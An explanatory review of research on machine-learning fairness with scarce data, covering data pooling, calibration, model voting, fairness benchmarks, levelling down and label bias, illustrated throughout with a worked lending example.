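Much of these swings is probably due to chance, as Shen and colleagues acknowledge for Hospital 199. That hospital's patients are 96% white, so a test set of 400 would include about seven Black patients, and two of them could account for a change of 25 points. The results show that a rising AUC doesn't guarantee better predictions for a small group, but they are too noisy to show how often borrowing data harms such a group.

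In a second, larger experiment, the researchers trained five kinds of model to predict income from 4,000 South Dakota census records, then added 12,000 records from California and tested on South Dakotans. Four of the models lost 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy overall and 2.3 to 3.5 points for the worst-served racial group. The fifth, a boosted-tree model called XGBoost, showed no significant loss. The researchers found no significant change in the gap between groups, and attributed this to how much the sizes of the best- and worst-served groups varied in the test set.

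The researchers also started with a training set in which a quarter of the records came from South Dakota, and enlarged it. Accuracy rose steadily, though for those four models it never reached the level achieved with the 4,000 South Dakota records alone. A developer who pooled the two states' data and then subsampled the pool, as in the single-source experiments, would see the steady rise but miss the loss in accuracy.

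Waiting for the original source to produce more records does not entirely avoid distribution shift, because people and circumstances change. The best addition to the South Dakota data was South Dakota data from later years, but it was only slightly better than Louisiana data from the same year.

### How pooling can teach a model the wrong thing

Extra records can also introduce a pattern that neither source had alone. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied this with chest X-rays from four datasets, treating each as a hospital. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one dataset and 1.3% in another. In a pooled training set, the hospital an image comes from therefore helps predict whether the patient has pneumonia, though it doesn't help identify which patients within a hospital are ill. A model that uses this information will miss more cases where pneumonia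 is rare and raise more false alarms where it is common.

A network could tell two pairs of hospitals apart with 99.6% accuracy using only a patch of eight by eight pixels at the centre of the image.

Compton and colleagues trained models on each hospital alone and on each pair, for nine diagnostic labels. They tested on images from both hospitals and measured accuracy for four groups, the ill and healthy patients at each hospital. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), adding the second hospital lowered accuracy for the worst-served group, even though half the groups in the test came from that hospital. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for the patients whom the clue classifies correctly and fell for the others, which is strong evidence that the models were using it. When the researchers kept the training set the same size, adding the second hospital lowered the worst-served group's accuracy in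 51% of comparisons, so the extra images had offset some of the loss.

Removing healthy images until both hospitals had the same disease rate improved results in 45 of the 47 cases where adding the second hospital's data had done harm, but only 33 of these ended up better than with the original hospital's data alone. It made results worse in 26 of the 61 cases where the second hospital's data had helped, probably because it discarded data.

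These groups were not demographic, but the same thing could happen to a demographic group. Suppose most of the lender's new records on group B came from a second lender with more defaults. A model could learn to treat that lender's way of filling in forms as a sign of default. If group B's applications tend to resemble that lender's, the model would refuse more group B applicants who would repay.

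### A thousand more records for each hospital

Tan, Shen and Chen studied ethnic groups directly in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, published in April 2026. They used the same 12 hospitals, training a model for each on 1,000 of its records and testing it on 400. They then added 1,000 training records from one other hospital and measured how accuracy changed for Black patients, white patients and a mixed category called "Other". As a control, they added 1,000 more records from the original hospital instead.

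The effects of adding another hospital's records differed by group. At Hospital 458, with logistic regression, every added hospital improved accuracy overall and for both Black and white patients, but nearly every one reduced it for patients in the Other category. At Hospital 420, additions improved accuracy overall and for white patients but sometimes reduced it considerably for Black patients and those in the Other category. Adding more records from the original hospital generally helped, but records from at least one other hospital usually helped more. Distribution shift is therefore not always harmful, and another hospital's records can happen to correct a weakness in the original ones.

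Tan and colleagues then tested two common rules for choosing a source. Group balancing here meant choosing the hospital with the highest share, or the highest number, of patients from the group. Distribution matching meant choosing the hospital whose patients from that group most resembled the patients the model will be used for, as measured by the score from the 2024 paper. Neither rule predicted which additions would improve a group's accuracy for logistic regression or boosted trees. Both rules did for a neural network designed for sequences, but only for Black patients.

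This is good evidence against relying on either rule, but weaker evidence that the rules have no effect. A 400-person test set at Hospital 420 would include about 18 Black patients, so a single wrong prediction would lower the group's accuracy by more than 5 points, and noise of that size can hide a moderate relationship.

The researchers repeated the test on MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, treating elective, emergency and urgent admissions as separate sources. Adding elective patients to urgent ones raised overall accuracy by 0.9 points but lowered it by 1.1 points for Hispanic patients. However, their correlations for this database are unreliable because two tables assign the same accuracy figures to different groups. The figures that one table compares with changes in Black patients' share appear under Hispanic patients in the other, and the remaining groups are mismatched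 too.

### Mean discrepancy

Tan and colleagues propose a different guide, which they call *mean discrepancy*. This is the difference between the share of a group that a model predicts to be positive and the share that really is. For a group of n people with FP false positives and FN false negatives,

mean discrepancy = |FP − FN|/n.

In the lender's original table, the classifier approved 73 people in group B, but only 60 would repay. The mean discrepancy is 13/200 (6.5%) for group B and 4/200 (2%) for group A.

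The overall error rate, (FP + FN)/n, can't be smaller than the mean discrepancy, |FP − FN|/n, so accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the mean discrepancy. If a group's outcomes are unusual, a model trained mostly on other people may predict too many or too few positives for it, which limits the model's accuracy for that group. Adding a source where the outcome is more common, or less common, could correct this. In the experiments, additions that reduced a minority group's mean discrepancy tended to raise its accuracy.

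But much of that relationship is arithmetic, since both quantities are calculated from the same errors. A low mean discrepancy doesn't guarantee accuracy either. If the classifier wrongly approved 40 people in group B and wrongly refused another 40, its mean discrepancy would be zero but its error rate would be 40%.

Using mean discrepancy to choose a source also has a practical problem. Tan and colleagues' rule is to add the source that most reduces the group's mean discrepancy on the test set. To apply it, a developer has to obtain each source, train a model with it and compare the predictions with known outcomes for the group. At that point the developer could measure accuracy directly. Mean discrepancy is therefore more useful for explaining why a source helped than for choosing one without trying it.

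Accuracy can be misleading here. In most of the 12 hospitals, between 5 and 10% of patients died, so a model that predicted survival for everyone would be right at least 90% of the time. It would also miss every death, which is a false negative rate of 100% in every group. Adding data from another source could therefore improve a group's accuracy while making the model miss more of that group's deaths.

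### Choosing a source and calibrating the model

Tan and colleagues also compared choosing data with *calibration*, which adjusts a finished model's scores so that, for example, about 20% of patients with a score of 20% die. They fitted the adjustment on 200 held-out patients. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, median and worst source for each group.

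| Group | Calibration | Best source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | No | +4.2 ± 1.6 | +0.6 ± 2.6 | −4.1 ± 2.8 |
| Black | Yes | +3.4 ± 0.9 | +1.5 ± 1.1 | −5.9 ± 4.3 |
| Other | No | +6.1 ± 2.2 | +1.2 ± 3.2 | −3.4 ± 2.8 |
| Other | Yes | +8.7 ± 1.3 | +0.1 ± 1.7 | −13.0 ± 4.4 |
| White | No | +2.3 ± 0.3 | +0.7 ± 0.9 | −3.4 ± 2.7 |
| White | Yes | +2.8 ± 0.1 | +2.2 ± 0.1 | +1.2 ± 0.4 |

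Combining data addition with calibration improved the worst result only for white patients, from −3.4 to +1.2, although the researchers write that it gave "better worst-case outcomes". For Black patients the worst result fell from −4.1 to −5.9, which is within the margin of error. For the Other category it fell from −3.4 to −13.0, which exceeds the margin of error.

One possible reason is that the adjustment never changes the order of the patients' scores. If the threshold stays the same, calibrating therefore has the same effect on predictions as moving the threshold for everybody. A single adjustment can't raise the threshold for one group and lower it for another. At a typical hospital in the study, only about seven of the 200 patients used to fit the adjustment would belong to the Other category, so it would mostly suit white patients. Separate adjustments for each group would avoid this,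 but seven patients are far too few to fit one.

For Black patients, the choice of source made a bigger difference than calibration did, and the best and worst sources differed by more than 8 points. But the study identified the best source from the test results. When groups are this small, the best of a dozen results is partly due to luck, so a hospital that had to choose a source beforehand should expect a gain closer to the median. Without calibration, the median gain was about 1 point in every group, which was within the margin of error.

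Tan and colleagues conclude that choosing data well matters more than calibration, and that the two work best together. This is a change of emphasis for Chen, whose 2018 paper contrasted collecting data with adjusting models. Calibration is compatible with the 2018 paper's objection to giving up accuracy for fairness, because it is meant to improve accuracy. But the new conclusion weakens the case for treating data collection as an alternative to changing the model, because adding borrowed records may itself require a hospital to adjust its model.

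### Whether to collect more from the worse-served group

If a group's share of the training data doesn't reliably predict how well a model serves it, a developer needs to know when that share matters. Alloula and colleagues, whose answer depends on how differently a model represents two groups, proved a limit on the effect. Let ε measure how far apart the groups' representations are among people with the same outcome, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely separate. If two versions of a model use the same representations but differ in the mix of groups in their later training, a group's accuracy can differ between them by at most

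2ε + the difference in overall accuracy.

If ε is 0.02 and the two versions are equally accurate overall, changing the mix can alter either group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. A large ε doesn't prove that the mix matters, and estimates of ε tend to be too high for small groups.

Alloula and colleagues tried this on two large radiology models, each trained on more than a million images. The models separated images more by procedure and camera angle than by patients' age, ethnicity or gender. As predicted, balancing the training data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by procedure or angle raised average group accuracy by about 3 points. When hospitals pool images, differences in how they take X-rays may therefore matter more than differences in their patients. But the experiments changed only the mix of images, not the number, so they don't show what happens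 when a developer adds images. They also warn that people could misuse such results to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups.

Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, object to targeted collection for a different reason. They argue that gathering extra records from one group, as Chen and colleagues suggested, produces a sample far from representative of the real world. If the test set comes from the same sample, the accuracy measured on it will be misleading. They add that developers who only want to make groups' results more similar could save money by using existing techniques to alter the data they have.

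The objection is right about the test set, but a developer can solve this by testing on people drawn from the population the model will serve. The training set doesn't need the same proportions as that population, and oversampling a minority can even reduce overall error, as Rolf and colleagues' formula implies. Altering existing data also can't replace collecting more when a group's errors come from variance. The objection is stronger when the added people differ from the rest of their group. If the lender found its extra applicants from group B through a debt-advice charity, the new data would describe people in debt, and the lender's predictions for everyone else in the group could get worse.

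Developers could also choose individual records instead of whole sources or groups. Pang, Wang and colleagues (*Fairness Without Harm*, 2024) estimate how one training step on a candidate record would change both the model's error and a measure of unfairness on a small validation set. They add only records that should reduce unfairness without increasing error. The method needs group labels only for the validation set, and it still worked on photographs of faces when that set had about 400 images.

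In tests on faces, incomes and criminal records, choosing records this way usually produced less unfairness than adding random ones, at similar accuracy. The fairness measures included differences in selection rates as well as in error rates. The candidate records came from the same datasets as the original training records, so the tests don't show that the method can identify which records from another hospital or lender are safe to add.

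## Experiments that test fairness interventions when data are few

The advice to wait for more data before correcting a model for fairness holds only if early correction does worse than the alternatives. A lender with 1,000 records can correct its model, leave it alone, or train a better model on the same records. If better training closes the error gap between groups, the lender doesn't have to give up accuracy for fairness.

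### How much a prediction depends on the sample

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often a different training sample would have changed someone's prediction. One of their datasets was COMPAS, with 6,167 records of criminal defendants, where the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. They set some records aside for testing, sampled the rest with replacement 101 times, and trained a model on each sample, so each person in the test set got 101 predictions.

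Their measure, *self-consistency*, is the probability that two of these models, picked at random, agree about a person. If B₀ of the B models predict a negative outcome and B₁ a positive one,

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁/[B(B − 1)].

Suppose 81 of a lender's 101 models predict that an applicant will repay and 20 predict default. Self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 20 × 81)/(101 × 100) = 0.68. It would be 1 if the models were unanimous and just under 0.5 if they split 51 to 50, in which case the loan decision would depend almost entirely on which past borrowers were in the training set. The measure ignores the true outcome, so it can be 1 even when every model is wrong.

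With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the test cases had a consistency score below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority on each of those cases. Nearly a quarter scored close to 0.5. On the Adult census records, most people scored above 0.9, though predictions for men were less consistent than those for women.

Error gaps varied between models too. The COMPAS forests had average error rates of 36.9% for non-white defendants and 35.9% for white ones. One forest had rates of 40.5% and 31.5%, a gap of 9 points, though chance in the test set probably contributed. A developer who trained only that forest might have given up accuracy to correct a gap that came mostly from one sample.

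### Letting many models vote

Cooper and colleagues' remedy is to let the 101 models vote and to make no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency is below 0.75, which means at least 87 models must agree. In a second version, each of the 101 voters is itself a majority vote of several models (51 for COMPAS). These voters vary less than single models, so they agree more often and the method abstains less.

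On COMPAS, the two-stage vote reduced the forests' error from 36.9% to 32.3% for non-white defendants and from 35.9% to 30.2% for white defendants. It abstained on about 11% of each group, and dropping hard cases makes any method look better. If a coin toss decided those cases, the error rates would still be lower than before, at about 34% and 32%. The improvement needed no new records or fairness intervention, which is good evidence for trying better training first.

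Abstention rates also show how much instability comes from scarce data. With logistic regression, the one-stage vote abstained on more than 20% of people in COMPAS and in the German Credit data, which had 690 usable records. It abstained on 2 to 4% of people in datasets of about 30,000 and on 1 to 2% in the largest ones. More flexible models stayed unstable on larger datasets. Random forests failed to reach 0.75 for almost half the people in a dataset of 138,554.

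### Whether the benchmarks were close to fair

Cooper and colleagues drew the much broader conclusion that fairness methods are often unnecessary in practice, which would mean that much of the research on correcting models has been correcting noise. In nearly every task they tested, they found gaps of no more than about 3 points before any intervention, with Adult as the main exception.

The conclusion depends partly on an unusual calculation. The paper defines false positive and false negative rates in the standard way, as shares of the actual negatives and actual positives. But in its results tables, the two figures for each group add up to the group's overall error rate, so they are shares of the whole group. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the tables give false negative figures of 20.7% for white defendants and 18.3% for non-white defendants. About 39% of the white defendants and 49%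 of the non-white defendants reoffended, so the model missed 53% of white reoffenders and 37% of non-white reoffenders, a gap of 16 points instead of 2.4. The same recalculation raises the false positive gap from 2.1 points to 8.

The next table does this for random forests on seven tasks. Gaps are in percentage points and averaged over single models, before any voting.

| Task and groups compared | Records | Overall error gap | False positive gap: published | Recalculated | False negative gap: published | Recalculated |
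|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 6,167 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 9 | 0.9 | 12 |
| Taiwanese credit cards, sex | 30,000 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.7 | 1 |
| Adult income, sex | 30,162 | 12.2 | 6.0 | 10 | 6.3 | 10 |
| Californian public health insurance, race | 138,554 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| Californian income, race | 195,665 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.7 | 4 |
| New York mortgages, ethnicity | 244,107 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 7 | 0.4 | 2 |
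| Californian employment, sex | 378,817 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 8 | 1.2 | 0 |

On Adult, the recalculation changes which group is worse off. The model missed 47% of high-earning women and 37% of high-earning men, close to the 45% and 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. The published figures suggest that it misses more high-earning men, but only because more men earn that much.

The claim that benchmarks are close to fair therefore holds for overall error in most tasks, and for all three measures on the credit card and health insurance data. It fails for COMPAS and Adult, two of the datasets that fairness researchers use most. Dataset size doesn't explain the pattern well, since the largest dataset in the table has a false positive gap of 8 points.

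The vote did not close the COMPAS gaps. The figures below cover only people for whom the method made a prediction, with rates recalculated in the standard way.

| Random forests on COMPAS | Single model | Two-stage vote | One-stage vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate, both groups | 0% | 11% | 54% |
| False positive rate, non-white | 35% | 30% | 20% |
| False positive rate, white | 26% | 17% | 10% |
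| False negative rate, non-white | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| False negative rate, white | 51% | 51% | 54% |

The two-stage vote made the predictions more accurate and wrongly flagged fewer people in both groups. But the false positive rate fell more for white defendants, so the gap between the groups grew from 9 to 13 percentage points.

Cooper and colleagues show that a developer who corrects a single model may be correcting a gap between groups that arose by chance, and that voting can reduce error for both groups. But they did not test a fairness intervention alongside the vote, so their results don't show that correcting the averaged model would have been a mistake.

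### Who bears the abstentions

Someone still has to decide the cases on which the models abstain. On COMPAS, the models abstained equally often for both groups, but elsewhere they did not. With random forests and the one-stage vote, the method abstained on 28% of men and 11% of women in Adult. In the New York mortgage data it abstained on 36% of non-white applicants and 29% of white ones, and in Texas on 32% of Hispanic applicants and 26% of others. The two-stage vote reduced these differences to 2 to 4 percentage points.

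Cooper and colleagues consider uneven abstention arguably better than uneven and arbitrary prediction. Results on Adult give this view some support, since the models would have been wrong about nearly 40% of the people they abstained on, compared with 17% of people overall. But whether an applicant benefits depends on what happens after the model abstains. A careful loan officer may do better than the model, while a three-week queue or a prejudiced officer could turn a difference in abstention rates into a new disadvantage that error gaps don't measure.

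With very few data, the method also leaves most decisions to people. Decision trees trained on the German Credit data abstained on 65% of applicants and rated at least 97% of the rest as good risks.

### Choosing one model from many

If many models are about equally accurate, a developer could also pick the fairest instead of letting them vote. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) studied the set of all models whose accuracy is within a small tolerance of the best possible. They found that a model drawn at random from this set is much less fair than the fairest model in it, so a developer who chooses on accuracy alone is likely to miss a fairer model that is about as accurate.

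The tolerance can be small. In the lender's original example, closing the gap in false negative rates lowered accuracy by half a percentage point, and many lenders would consider the two models equally good.

However, Dai and colleagues' set is idealized. It includes every possible assignment of predictions to people, even some that no training method could produce, and it assumes the true probabilities are known. A lender with little data has to use a small test set to find the fairest model, and the more models it compares, the more likely it is to pick one that looks fairest by chance. Cooper and colleagues object that choosing a single model only replaces the arbitrariness of the training sample with the arbitrariness of the choice. If two equally accurate models make different predictions about someone, that person still has no good explanation for the decision.

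### Which methods helped every group

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of fairness methods with carefully tuned ordinary training. It tested thirteen methods on seven image datasets of 10,000 to 200,000 images each, and tuned every method separately on each dataset. It tuned ordinary training just as carefully, which earlier comparisons often failed to do. The choice of optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters) affected both fairness and accuracy, as did whether training started from a pretrained network.

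A method passes their test for *fairness without harm* if no group has a higher error than under ordinary training. For seven of the methods, the table shows on how many datasets each one improved performance for both groups, worsened it for both, and narrowed the gap between them. Performance means accuracy, or AUC for the two medical datasets.

| Method | Both groups better | Both groups worse | Gap narrower |
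|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment: random changes to training images | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| FSCL: similar internal representations for both groups | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Resampling | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DFR: retraining only the last layer | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| GroupDRO: training on the worst-served group's error | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| GapReg: a penalty on differences between groups | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| FIS: choosing records by estimated effect on fairness | 0 | 6 | 2 |

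RandAugment randomly distorts training images to add variety, without regard to group. It was the only method that improved results for both groups every time, but it narrowed the gap between them on only two datasets. GroupDRO and GapReg each narrowed the gap on five datasets, and each worsened results for both groups on five. FSCL came closest to narrowing the gap while improving results for both groups. Most gains and losses were small, often less than one percentage point, and many of the methods were statistically indistinguishable.

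FIS is Pang and colleagues' method for selecting records, which they had reported reduces unfairness while keeping accuracy similar. Here, at least compared with a carefully tuned baseline, it gave worse results for both groups on six datasets and widened the gap between them on the seventh.

The benchmark also shows how hard it is to guarantee that an intervention will not harm either group. DFR improved performance for both groups on all seven datasets when measured on the validation data used to choose among models, but on only two when measured on the test data. The datasets each had at least 10,000 images, and a developer with 500 could be far less confident of avoiding harm.

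A developer with almost no data might instead use a general model that someone else has trained. The benchmark included large vision-language models from 2024 and 2025, which answered questions about the images without training on the task. On one set of faces, Google's Gemma 3 was more accurate at recognising gender than the specially trained network (97% against 93%) and had a smaller gap between racial groups. It was 12 points less accurate at another task, recognising wavy hair. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. Across five datasets, the average gap for LLaVA rose from 3.9 points in the smallest version to 7.3 in the largest, while Gemma's fell from 10.5 to 3.2.

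An earlier benchmark also supports choosing a suitable model before adding a fairness intervention when the data are tabular. *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 400 combinations of models and methods on ten datasets. XGBoost without an intervention was often both more accurate and fairer than neural networks with one. The study measured fairness by whether a score means the same thing in every group, so this result doesn't directly concern error gaps. Some interventions did bring substantial improvements, so they are still worth considering after choosing a model.

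### Correcting a model with 500 known group members

None of these benchmarks tested small samples. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) came closer in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*. They trained a network to predict income from the Adult records and penalised it whenever a second part, the adversary, could predict people's sex from the network's internal representation.

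Only the adversary needs data labelled by sex, so the researchers gave it 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 labelled examples. In most cases 500 examples, or 1.5% of the training data, had a marked effect on the fairness measures. Samples of only high earners were best for equalising true positive rates, and samples of only low earners were best for equalising true negative rates. Samples with equal numbers of men and women worked much better than random ones and gave steadier results, but they also reduced accuracy more.

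This is encouraging for a lender that has plenty of repayment records but rarely knows its applicants' ethnicity. It is weaker evidence about a lender with only 500 records in total, because the income model always had its full training set. Even 500 records that include sex can be hard to collect. Only 15% of the high earners were women, so finding the 250 women needed for a balanced sample of 500 high earners would mean asking about 1,700 high earners for their sex.

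### Very small subgroups

In *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) tried to make predictions similar across combinations of sex, ethnicity and age. Their training objective included a penalty that grows with any statistical association between the predictions and these attributes. They trained on about 5,000 COMPAS records, which included fewer than 20 Hispanic men of any given age.

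Two versions of the penalty reduced a measure of the differences between subgroups' predictions by more than 80%. Accuracy fell from 66.3% to 63.2% with one version and to 64.6% with the other, which means roughly 40 and 20 more wrong predictions in a test set of about 1,200 people. The aim was demographic parity, which usually lowers accuracy at any sample size when recorded outcomes differ between groups, so the loss cannot all be due to scarce data.

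The same penalty increased prediction error much less on a dataset of 100,000 motor insurance policies. With the first version, the researchers' measure of error rose by 0.5%, compared with 5.3% on COMPAS. But the groups' predictions differed far less to begin with in the insurance data, and the task was different, so sample size may have had little to do with the smaller increase.

Some differences remained among the youngest and oldest defendants. Lee and colleagues tried copying records until every combination of age, sex and ethnicity in the training set had at least 30 records. This made predictions more even but raised the average squared error of the predicted probabilities from about 0.215 with no penalty to 0.233. Giving everyone the same probability would produce an error of about 0.25, so copying removed roughly half of the model's improvement over that baseline. Copying also could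 not help 83-year-old Hispanic men, who appeared only in the validation data and so had no training records to copy.

Early interventions can change a model's behaviour when data are few, and the resulting loss of accuracy ranges from slight to severe. To test the 2018 advice, an experiment would have to apply an intervention to whole training sets of several sizes and compare it with equally careful ordinary training at each size, and none of these experiments did so.

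### Levelling down

A fairness method can narrow the gap between groups while making the model perform worse for all of them. When Tan, Hu and Zhang used GapReg to train a model that detects malignant skin lesions, the gap in AUC between younger and older patients narrowed from 4.1 points to 3.1. AUC fell in both groups, from 84.7 to 82.6 in the worse-served group and from 88.8 to 85.6 in the better-served group.

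Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that leveling down, which narrows a gap by making the better-off group worse off, is a common result of how researchers define fairness. A gap shrinks in the same way whether one group does better or the other does worse, so minimizing it doesn't favor helping over hurting. They argue that anyone who levels down should have to justify it, and that researchers rarely report enough to show whether it has happened.

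Some apparent cases are less objectionable. An employer with ten jobs to fill who selects fewer people from one group must select more from another, so somebody gains. Hardt and colleagues offer another possible defence, that equal-error rules push lenders to collect better data, but that incentive doesn't help a patient whose melanoma was missed.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell instead propose *levelling up*, which sets a minimum standard for every group. Suppose the lender may refuse at most 15% of the applicants in each group who would repay. It already refuses only 10% of them in group A, so nothing changes for that group. In group B it refuses 25%, so it has to approve six more applicants who would repay, along with about as many who will default. The gap falls from 15 points to 5, and the lender bears most of the cost.

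This answers the objection that fairness must harm the better-served group, but whether a change harms a group also depends on the measure used. When the lender lowered B's threshold to match A's false negative rate, it refused far fewer creditworthy people in B, but B's overall error rate rose from 21.5% to 22.5%. The change therefore harmed B by the benchmark's test, which uses overall error, but helped B as measured by the false negative rate, which matters most to people who would have repaid.

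A model trained on 500 records is usually far from the best possible, so there is more room to improve it for everyone, as voting did on COMPAS. But scarce data also make it harder to check whether a model meets a minimum standard. With 60 known repayers in group B, the lender can't reliably tell a false negative rate of 15% from one of 20%, so it may fall short of the standard without knowing it.

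## Models in which the missing data arrive biased or never arrive

A lender that waits for more data may get records that are inaccurate or that leave out the people it knows least about. Its staff might record late payments as defaults more readily for group B than for group A. This is label bias, in which recorded outcomes differ systematically from the true ones for one group. The lender also never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, so its labels are selective, meaning they cover only people who received a favourable decision.

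### More records of the same mistake

Suppose 60% of the people in group B with a certain profile repay their loans, but staff record a fifth of those who repay as defaulters. The recorded repayment rate is then 48%. The lender approves any profile whose recorded rate is above 50%. It would approve this one if it knew the true rate, but its actual decision depends on how many records it has.

| Records with this profile | Typical sampling error | Chance that the lender approves |
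|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | about a third |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | about 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | about 0.003% |

With 100 records, the decision is often right by luck, but with 10,000 it almost never is, because the extra records only bring the estimate closer to the wrong figure. The false negative rate for these applicants therefore rises towards 100% as the data grow. The same can happen when the recorded outcome is a poor substitute for the real one, as when an American health-care algorithm used patients' costs to measure how ill they were.

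Testing may not reveal the problem, because the test records contain the same mistakes. In the lender's original test, 60 people in group B would repay, and the classifier approved 45 of them. If staff record a random fifth of those 60 as defaulters, the records list 48 repayers, and the classifier approved 36 of them. The measured false negative rate is still 25%. But nine rightly approved people now count as false positives, so the measured false positive rate rises from 20% to 24%.

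### When a fairness constraint recovers the best classifier

Random mislabelling of this kind distorts one error rate but not the other. Blum and Stangl (2019) used this in *Recovering from Biased Data* to show that a fairness constraint can make a classifier more accurate.

In their model, group B makes up a share r of the population, and the bias affects only B's records. Each true positive stays in the data with probability β₊ and each true negative with probability β₋. Staff then mislabel each remaining positive as a negative with probability ν. The best possible classifier selects the same share of each group and misclassifies each person with probability η, so the two groups have the same true rate of good outcomes.

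A developer who has only the biased records looks for the classifier with the fewest recorded errors among those that satisfy equal opportunity (equal true positive rates). Blum and Stangl proved that this search finds the best classifier for the *true* outcomes if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0.

The first condition ensures that the best classifier has fewer recorded errors than one that refuses everyone, and the second ensures that it has fewer than one that approves everyone.

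Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants, 750 from group A and 250 from group B. In each group, half have a strong profile and repay 60% of the time, and half have a weak profile and repay 40% of the time. Staff again mislabel a fifth of B's repayers as defaulters, so B's strong applicants seem to repay 48% of the time.

| Policy | Errors according to the records | True errors |
|---|---|---|
| Approve strong applicants in A, refuse everyone in B | 400 | 425 |
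| Approve strong applicants in both groups | 405 | 400 |
| Refuse everyone | 475 | 500 |

Without a constraint, the lender chooses the first policy because it has the fewest recorded errors. Equal opportunity excludes that policy, since it approves 60% of the repayers in A and none in B. The lender then chooses the second policy, which has five more recorded errors but 25 fewer actual errors. A developer who measured accuracy on these records would conclude that the fairness constraint had reduced it, when it had in fact increased it.

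The constraint works here because group A is large and has accurate records. The lender could also satisfy the constraint by refusing everybody, but that would add too many errors in A. If B made up more than five sixths of the applicants, refusing everybody would produce fewer recorded errors, and the constraint would make the outcome worse. When B makes up at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third, both conditions hold no matter how severe the bias is.

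Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also extended the result to populations where some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others', up to a limit.

Other interventions can fail where equal opportunity succeeds. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which mislabelling distorts, so the best classifier violates it on the recorded data. Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity, because if repayers are missing from B's records, the best classifier appears to select too few people from B. That objection doesn't apply when the only problem is mislabelling, because mislabelling leaves selection rates unchanged. Sharma and Deshpande's conditions for demographic parity hold in the example above.

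Reweighting B's records until their share of positives matches A's corrects for either missing positives or mislabelling, but it can fail when staff mislabel some people and leave out others. Suppose 100 of 400 people in group B would repay, and the best classifier identifies them perfectly. Staff leave out 200 of the 300 defaulters and record half of the repayers as defaulters. The records now show 50 repayers among 200 people, still 25%, so if A's share is also 25%, reweighting changes nothing. But in these records, the true repayers look as likely to default as to repay.

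This theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the groups' true rates are equal. In the lender's original table, 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay. If the 30% is accurate, equalizing false negative rates reduces accuracy, as it did when the lender lowered B's threshold. If the true rate is 60% in both groups and staff mislabel half of B's repayers, the records also show 30%, but the constraint may improve accuracy. The lender can't tell from the records alone which case it is in. Blum and Stangl defend the assumption for some settings, such as when two groups commit a crime at similar rates but the police arrest one group far more often.

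The theorem shows that more data of the same kind would not remove the need for the constraint. It assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't show that the constraint works well with 500 records. Waiting for more data can make recovery impossible if the bias recurs, a case that Sharma and Deshpande also modelled. If staff mislabel a fifth of B's still correctly labelled repayers in every round of record-keeping, the first condition holds in the lender's example for four rounds and fails in the fifth, when staff have mislabelled 67% of all B's repayers.

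### How refused people stay out of the data

People whom staff mislabel still appear in the records, but Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, studied employers who never observe how the people they turn away would have performed. They treated hiring as a *bandit problem*, in which a gambler learns how well a slot machine (a "one-armed bandit") pays only by playing it.

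In their model, N firms hire one worker each, one firm after another. Each firm sees K₁ candidates from the majority and K₂ from the minority, with observable characteristics x, such as test scores. A candidate's skill is

y = x′θ_g + ε,

where θ_g describes how characteristics translate into skill in group g, and ε is unpredictable. The firms don't know θ_g. They estimate it separately for each group from the skills of everyone hired so far, which all firms can see, and each firm hires the candidate with the highest predicted skill. The firms have no prejudice, and the two groups are in fact identical.

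Bad luck with early hires can still lead firms to almost never hire minority candidates. Suppose skill equals the test score on average in both groups, and scores have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. The first few minority hires happen to do badly, so the firms estimate that a minority candidate's skill is 0.4 times the score. A minority candidate who scores 5 then has a predicted skill of 2. With one majority candidate, the firm hires the minority candidate if the majority candidate scores below 2, which happens 31% of the time. With ten majority candidates, all ten must score below 2, which happens about once in 128,000 rounds.

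Firms that overestimate minority candidates correct the mistake without help, because they hire some, see the results and lower their estimate. Underestimation lasts because it keeps firms from collecting the data that would correct it. The total number of examples grows with every hire, but the number from the minority group stays the same, so firms make no progress along that group's learning curve. They can't detect the underestimation by measuring false negative rates, because they would need to know the skills of the people they turned away.

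Komiyama and Noda call it *perpetual underestimation* when firms hire nobody from a group after an initial sampling phase. They measure the cost as *regret*, the total difference between the expected skill of the best candidate and that of the candidate hired:

Reg(N) = Σ (best available expected skill − expected skill of the person hired).

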